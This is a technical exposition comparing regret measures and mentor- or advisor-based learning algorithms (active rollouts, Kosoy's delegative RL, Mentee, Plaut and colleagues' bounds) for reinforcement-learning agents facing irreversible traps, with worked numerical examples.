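Kolobov and colleagues assume that the planner knows every transition probability and can work out which states are dead ends, but a learner facing the two doors lacks this knowledge. By the earlier argument, if entering Hell carries a penalty of $D$, the learner's expected penalty is at least $D/2$ in at least one of $M_L$ and $M_R$. Raising $D$ therefore increases the worst-case expected penalty without helping the learner choose. The learner cannot avoid state regret in the worst case either. At $\gamma = 0.99$, state regret is at least 50 in one of the two MDPs after the first step, and policy regret is at least $(T-1)/2$.

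A separate charge helps a designer compare algorithms when the learner has some evidence. If the sign points to Heaven with probability 0.9, an agent that follows it has a state regret of 10 in both MDPs, and an agent that does the opposite has a state regret of 90. Both agents have a residual regret of 0.

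## Benchmarks that rely on a mentor, an advisor or requested trials

A learner in front of the two doors has to guess because $M_L$ and $M_R$ look the same until it has chosen. If it can ask someone who knows which door leads to Heaven, a single question gives it a start-state regret of 1 in both MDPs, the lowest any agent can have.

An agent that asks for help at every step never becomes independent, so researchers try to bound the amount of help as well as the regret. Their proposals differ in what the agent can ask for and in which states the benchmark starts from. If it starts from the agent's own states, the regret can again omit the loss from entering a trap, even though a helper was available to prevent it.

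### Trials on request

The help can consist of information alone. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard, Mann, Ortner and Mannor let the learner specify a policy and request rollouts of it, which are sampled transitions under that policy. In a large class of multichain MDPs, their algorithm has what they call an active regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, and it requests rollouts only when needed, for a total of about $\log T$ transitions. It also did better than R-MAX and UCRL, the forerunner of UCRL2, in some small grid worlds.

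Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier works that use outside help to bound regret in multichain MDPs, this one and Kosoy's. They group other work with mentors separately because its reward guarantees take the agent's earlier errors as given. By their classification, active regret includes the loss from entering traps.

A rough calculation shows why a logarithmic number of trials can be enough. Suppose the state $A$ in the earlier environment has another action, which gives the same reward as the first but leads to the trap $z$ with probability 0.01. The learner requests trials of this action and avoids it if any trial ends in $z$. If the learner overlooks the trap, it can lose at most about $T$, so the probability of overlooking it must be at most $1/T$ to keep the expected loss near 1. That takes 917 trials for $T = 10{,}000$ and 1,375 for $T = 1{,}000{,}000$.

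The number of trials needed also depends on how rarely the action leads to the trap. If it leads to $z$ with probability 0.0001, the learner needs about 92,000 trials for a run of only 10,000 steps. The danger is still large, because an agent that uses this action throughout the run loses about 3,311 of the available reward of 9,000. So a logarithmic number of trials is enough in each fixed MDP as $T$ grows, but no single number works for all MDPs at a given $T$.

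Plaut and colleagues raise an objection of this kind to the bound in *Active Roll-outs*. They first objected that the bound is linear in the worst case. In the 2026 version of their paper, they make the milder objection that the bound contains a parameter specific to each MDP, whereas their own bound holds uniformly over all MDPs that meet their assumptions.

### An advisor who acts when asked

In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy's proposal, the agent can hand over a step to an advisor. The advisor then acts in the environment, and the agent observes both the action and its result. The benchmark is the optimal policy from the initial state:

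$$\mathrm{Reg}(\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\big[V^*(s_1) - V^\pi(s_1)\big],$$

where $V^\pi(s_1)$ is the discounted value that the agent and the advisor achieve together. An agent in $A$ that takes the exit to $z$ at once has a regret of 0.8999 at $\gamma = 0.9999$, and this rises towards 0.9 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The measure therefore counts the cost of traps.

The advisor must meet two conditions in every state. First, it takes only actions that preserve the optimal gain, so it never enters a trap by choice. Second, with probability greater than some $\varepsilon$, it takes an action that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Kosoy calls such an advisor $\varepsilon$-sane, but it can still perform poorly. In a bandit problem, where no action is dangerous, an advisor that chooses at random qualifies, and an agent that always delegates to it learns nothing and keeps a large regret.

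Kosoy's algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with a safety check.

1. The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses. Each one describes both the transition probabilities and the advisor's behaviour.
2. At the start of each interval of about $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ steps, the agent draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the optimal policy for it.
3. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action in this state under every hypothesis it has not yet ruled out. If so, the agent acts. Otherwise it delegates.
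4. The agent updates its beliefs from what it observes, including the advisor's choices, and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

The check works because a sane advisor never lowers the optimal gain. If the true hypothesis is still on the list, any action that passes the check is one the real advisor might take, so it is safe.

For example, suppose that $A$ offers only two actions, staying for a reward of 0.9 and taking the exit. Under one hypothesis, the exit leads to $z$ and the advisor always stays. Under the other, the exit leads to Heaven and the advisor takes it one time in ten. An agent that draws the second hypothesis wants to exit, but the advisor would never exit under the first, so the agent delegates. Each time the advisor stays, the odds of the second hypothesis fall by a tenth. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely and $\eta = 0.01$,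 the agent discards the second after the advisor has stayed 44 times. It then remains in $A$ for good, having learned that the exit is dangerous without trying it. If the exit led to Heaven, the agent would wrongly give up on it only if the advisor stayed in all 44 delegations, which has a probability of about 0.01.

With suitable parameters, regret is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, where the effective horizon is 10,000 steps, these are 0.1 and 10, up to constant factors. Without normalisation, a regret of 0.1 is a loss of 1,000 out of a possible 10,000 in reward over that horizon.

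The factor in front of $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ can be large because it grows with $N^{3/2}$, which is 1,000 for a hundred hypotheses. With that many hypotheses, $N^{3/2}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ alone is less than 1 only when the effective horizon exceeds $10^{12}$ steps. The theorem also assumes finite sets of states and actions and a finite list of hypotheses that contains the truth. Plaut and colleagues add that computing such Bayesian beliefs is intractable without strong assumptions, and that both earlier bounds grow linearly with the number of states. The second point is not obvious for Kosoy's bound, which the theorem states in terms of the number of hypotheses.

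Plaut and colleagues also object that Kosoy bounds how regret depends on the discount factor, not how it grows over time. The 2026 version presents this as a difference in setting, because "no regret" in Kosoy's theorem means that the average regret tends to 0 as $\gamma$ tends to 1. Kosoy's agent does have to be set up afresh for each $\gamma$, and no single agent improves indefinitely. But this does not weaken the treatment of traps, because a longer effective horizon gives a permanent loss more weight and the average regret must still tend to 0.

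### Mentee and the return of the agent's own history

Mentee, an agent from Cohen and colleagues that leaves exploration to a mentor, considers every computable environment, not only finite MDPs. When it does not defer to the mentor, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs.

The rule for when to defer uses expected information gain. Let $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ be the amount that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to learn from following the mentor for $m$ steps. It measures this amount by how far its beliefs about the environment and the mentor would move. Mentee then defers at step $t$ with probability

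$$\beta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\ \sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}(h_{<t})\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is now a constant that sets how readily the agent explores. The weights add up to at most 1, and half of the total belongs to the term for a single step. If one step with the mentor would yield one unit of information and $\eta = 0.1$, that term contributes 0.05 to the probability. The sum includes expectations from up to $m-1$ steps ago so that Mentee has a reasonable chance of continuing to defer for all $m$ steps, since some lessons take several steps to learn.

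Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If it kept deferring with a probability above some fixed level, it would learn an infinite amount. The probability of deferring therefore tends to 0. By then Mentee predicts accurately what would happen if it followed the mentor and what will happen if it follows its own plan, and it chooses whichever looks better. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1,

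$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \big[V_\mu^{\text{Mentee}}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\text{mentor}}(h_{<t})\big] \ge 0,$$

provided that the effective horizon stays bounded. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and may do better. The theorem gives no rate.

Both values in this formula start from $h_{<t}$, the history that Mentee has produced, so the formula, like asymptotic optimality, does not count the reward lost by entering a trap. If Mentee has entered $z$, the mentor's value is also computed from $z$ and the difference is 0, although a mentor who had acted alone from the beginning would still be earning 0.9 per step in $A$.

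Deferring all exploration to a mentor makes this outcome less likely but does not rule it out. Cohen and colleagues state that Mentee has no overall guarantee of safety, because it may generalise badly and destroy itself while exploiting its beliefs. If Mentee is wrongly confident that the exit from $A$ leads to Heaven, it enters $z$ without asking the mentor, like the Bayes-optimal agent described earlier.

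Watching the mentor does not correct that belief either. Mentee's beliefs about the mentor's policy and the environment are independent, so seeing the mentor always avoid the exit changes only its beliefs about the mentor. In Kosoy's algorithm, each hypothesis covers the environment and the advisor jointly, so 44 refusals are strong evidence that the exit is dangerous.

In the grid-world simulation described earlier, where traps gave −30 per step forever, the mentor avoided every trap but otherwise moved at random. Each cell at least five moves from the start had a 20 per cent chance of holding a dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 ± 2.5 per cent of steps and received more reward on average than the mentor did. The fraction of steps on which it deferred fell slowly. When the mentor led Mentee away from a dispenser, Mentee was slow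 to return because its planning was approximate.

The agents initially regarded each unvisited cell as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, so the expected reward for ending up in an unknown cell was about −7.3 per step. This gave Mentee a strong reason to stay on known cells when it acted on its own beliefs. The result shows that an agent can learn safely from a weak mentor, but with a more optimistic prior the same agent might have walked into traps by itself.

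### Two places to put the mentor

The difference between Mentee's guarantee and a regret bound from the start becomes explicit in Plaut and colleagues' work, which compares the agent with a mentor policy $\pi^m$. They consider two formulas. The first places the mentor in the agent's states:

$$R_{\text{shared}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s_t, \pi^m(s_t)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

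The second runs the mentor separately from $s_1$, through its own states $s_1^m, s_2^m, \dots$:

$$R_{\text{separate}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s_t^m, \pi^m(s_t^m)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Plaut and colleagues use the second formula, which counts the reward lost by entering a trap. If the mentor opens the door to Heaven and the agent opens the other door, the first formula gives a regret of 0 and the second gives $T-1$.

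The agent's start-state regret is $R_{\text{separate}}$ plus the mentor's own start-state regret, because the mentor's total reward cancels when the two are added. $R_{\text{separate}}$ therefore equals the agent's shortfall from the best policy when the mentor is optimal. An agent can match a suboptimal mentor and still fall short of the best policy.

Subtracting one formula from the other gives a split into state-based and action-based regret:

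$$
R_{\text{separate}}(T) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s_t^m, \pi^m(s_t^m)\big) - r\big(s_t, \pi^m(s_t)\big)\Big]}_{\text{state-based}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s_t, \pi^m(s_t)\big) - r(s_t, a_t)\Big]}_{\text{action-based}}.
$$

State-based regret compares the state the mentor has reached with the state the agent has reached, with the mentor acting in both. Action-based regret compares their actions in the agent's state, and is the same as $R_{\text{shared}}$. In the environment with $A$ and $z$, if the mentor always takes the first action and the agent exits at once, the action-based part over 10,000 steps is $-0.1$ and the state-based part is 8,999.1. These equal the current-state regret and the lost gain, respectively.

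The two splits do not always agree. Suppose the exit led through 100 further states, each with reward 0.9, before the agent reached $z$. The lost gain would include 0.9 per step from the second step on, because the agent's long-run prospects would already be gone. State-based regret uses only the immediate reward, so it would stay at 0 until the agent reached $z$ and its reward fell.

### Asking only in unfamiliar states

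The second formula is harder to bound because one early mistake can put the agent and the mentor in different states for the rest of the run. Plaut and colleagues also allow infinitely many states. In a finite MDP, an agent could eventually ask the mentor about every state, but a real machine is rarely in exactly the same situation twice, so the agent must decide when an old answer applies to a new state.

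They describe each state by $n$ numbers, so that states have distances between them, and assume what they call local generalization. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be how well action $a$ works in state $s$, in a sense made precise below. Then for some constant $L$ and all states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\big|\mu\big(s, \pi^m(s)\big) - \mu\big(s, \pi^m(s')\big)\big| \le L\,\|s - s'\|.$$

An action that the mentor chose in $s'$ works almost as well in a nearby state $s$ as the mentor's choice for $s$ itself. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the description of the state would have to place the two spots further apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or the description, but it must be able to measure how far a new state is from the nearest relevant state it has asked about. That requirement is strong, because an agent that mistakes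 a new danger for something familiar will not ask the mentor about it.

The algorithm combines this distance check with an ordinary learner that predicts the mentor's action.

1. The learner predicts an action $\tilde a$ for the current state.
2. The agent looks for a stored state within distance $\varepsilon$ where the mentor chose $\tilde a$.
3. If it finds one, it takes $\tilde a$.
4. If it finds none, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state with the answer.

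The agent also asks at random times, with probability $k/T$ per step, so that the learner has examples to learn from.

With the two doors, the agent asks the mentor only once, at the first step, because it has no stored states yet. The mentor points to the right door.

A wrong prediction in a familiar state does little harm. The distance check ensures that the mentor chose the same action in a state at most $\varepsilon$ away, so by local generalization the action is at most $L\varepsilon$ worse than the right one. The total harm is therefore at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of wrong predictions, which the learner keeps small.

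### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Plaut and colleagues first use this argument for an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. There $\mu_t(s,a)$ is the probability of getting through step $t$ without one, so the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities. The total extra risk has to tend to 0 as the run length $T$ grows, so a sublinear total is not enough. For example, if the agent adds a risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ at each step, the average extra risk vanishes as $T$ grows, but for $T = 10{,}000$ the agent faces a one per cent risk 10,000 times and almost certainly fails. The agent can make the total tend to 0 by choosing $\varepsilon$ and $k$ to suit $T$.

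The last step of the proof turns this result into a bound on $R_{\text{separate}}$. Let $\Delta_t$ be the largest difference, over all sets of states $X$, between the probability that the mentor is in $X$ at step $t$ and the probability that the agent is. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so state-based regret at step $t$ is at most $\Delta_t$. Both start in the same place, so $\Delta_1 = 0$. After that,

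$$\Delta_t \le \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \sup_X\, \mathbb{E}\big[P\big(X \mid s_i, \pi^m(s_i)\big) - P\big(X \mid s_i, a_i\big)\big],$$

where $P(X \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state lies in $X$. The left side compares two separate runs, but the right side involves only the states the agent visits. It asks how differently the mentor's action and the agent's action would have moved the agent from where it was. So a comparison in the agent's own states can control the cost of traps after all, as long as it compares where the actions lead as well as what they pay.

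Each term on the right has the same form as the extra risk in the catastrophe problem, where survival means that the next state lies in $X$. The algorithm never observes $\mu$, so its guarantee holds for every admissible definition of survival at once, including the worst choice of $X$ at each step. If the total extra risk is at most $\rho$, then $\Delta_t$ is at most $\rho$ at every step and state-based regret is at most $\rho T$. Taking the reward as $\mu$ also bounds action-based regret by $\rho$.

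The guarantee must hold for every definition of catastrophe. An agent that waits in front of the doors forever avoids Hell, but it gets no reward if waiting gives none. It fails this test because not entering Heaven is also an admissible definition of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues also stress that avoiding catastrophe in one particular MDP does not ensure high reward there, whereas an algorithm that avoids catastrophe under all definitions does ensure it.

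### How much help the agent needs

Suppose, for example, that one number between 0 and 1 describes each state, the agent has two actions, $L = 1$, and the mentor's policy is one of eight known candidates. If a learner follows the majority of the remaining candidates, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most three mistakes.

For a run of $10^8$ steps, Plaut and colleagues choose $k = T^{3/4} = 10^6$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/2} = 10^{-4}$. The agent checks its prediction at random on one step in a hundred, so three errors on checked steps correspond to at most about 300 over the whole run. Each error does at most 0.0001 of harm, so the total harm is at most 0.03. The agent's regret against the mentor is then at most about 3 million, or 0.03 per step. It asks the mentor roughly a million questions at random steps and some 20,000 more in unfamiliar states, which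 together make up about one per cent of all steps.

In general, both the regret and the number of questions are at most of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. The version that Plaut and colleagues published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026 derives this from three general reductions, so other learners can take the place of the one in the example. The set of candidate policies can be infinite if it is simple enough by one of two standard measures. A finite Littlestone dimension bounds the number of errors even when an opponent chooses the states. A finite VC dimension, which is a weaker condition, is enough if transitions are spread out, so that the next state never concentrates too heavily on a few possibilities. The number of questions also grows with the size of the region the agent travels through, because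 a larger region contains more unfamiliar states.

Both quantities are sublinear, but they grow almost linearly when states need many numbers to describe them. Ignoring constants, the agent asks on a fraction $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ of its steps. For $n = 1$, this falls to one per cent at $10^8$ steps. For $n = 10$, it is still 43 per cent at that point and reaches one per cent only at $10^{44}$ steps. A camera image takes far more than ten numbers, so for such inputs the theorem shows that independence is possible in principle but gives little indication of how long it would take.

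The slow rate does not come from traps, since an earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko for infinitely many states has the same exponent even though it assumes that the agent can recover from every error. At least in this comparison, a mentor makes up for the agent's inability to recover from some errors, without a worse dependence on $T$.

### When the mentor is poor or enters traps

These guarantees differ when the mentor is safe but too cautious. Suppose waiting in front of the doors gives a reward of 0.9 per step and the mentor always waits. Plaut and colleagues' agent copies the mentor and has almost no regret relative to the mentor, but its start-state regret over 10,000 steps is about 1,000. It cannot discover that Heaven gives a higher reward, because the algorithm learns only from the mentor's answers and does not use rewards.

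Kosoy's theorem does not apply to this mentor, who never takes an optimal action. It would apply if the mentor opened the right door with probability 0.05 and otherwise waited, and the agent would then reach Heaven after about 20 delegations on average. Kosoy's agent can therefore do much better than its advisor. Mentee can too, because it opens a door whenever its beliefs favour doing so, but that door may lead to Hell.

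A mentor who enters traps is a more serious problem. The next table shows how much depends on the mentor over 10,000 steps in the earlier environment with $A$ and $z$. In every row, an agent that copies its mentor exactly has a regret of 0 against that mentor.

| What the mentor does in $A$ | Mentor's reward | Start-state regret of an agent that copies it | Regret against the mentor of an agent that always takes the first action |
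|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always takes the first action | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the second action | 8,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Takes the action with a 0.0001 chance of leading to $z$ | 5,689 | 3,311 | −3,311 |
| Takes the exit at once | 1 | 8,999 | −8,999 |

A sublinear $R_{\text{separate}}$ gives sublinear start-state regret only if the mentor's own start-state regret is sublinear. As shown earlier, in a finite MDP, a mentor whose policy does not depend on $T$ meets this condition only if it never lowers the optimal gain. That is unrealistic for a human surgeon or driver. Plaut and colleagues do not assume such a mentor, and guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor.

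Kosoy does assume one, and the algorithm can make disaster likely even when the advisor rarely slips. In the example with two hypotheses about the exit from $A$, suppose the advisor takes the exit one time in a thousand even when it leads to $z$. The exit then passes the safety check, because the advisor sometimes takes it under both hypotheses. An agent that draws the favourable hypothesis takes the exit at once without delegating, and if it initially gives the two hypotheses equal probability, it has an even chance of doing so on the first step. The advisor, acting alone, would have stayed in $A$ for about a thousand steps on average.
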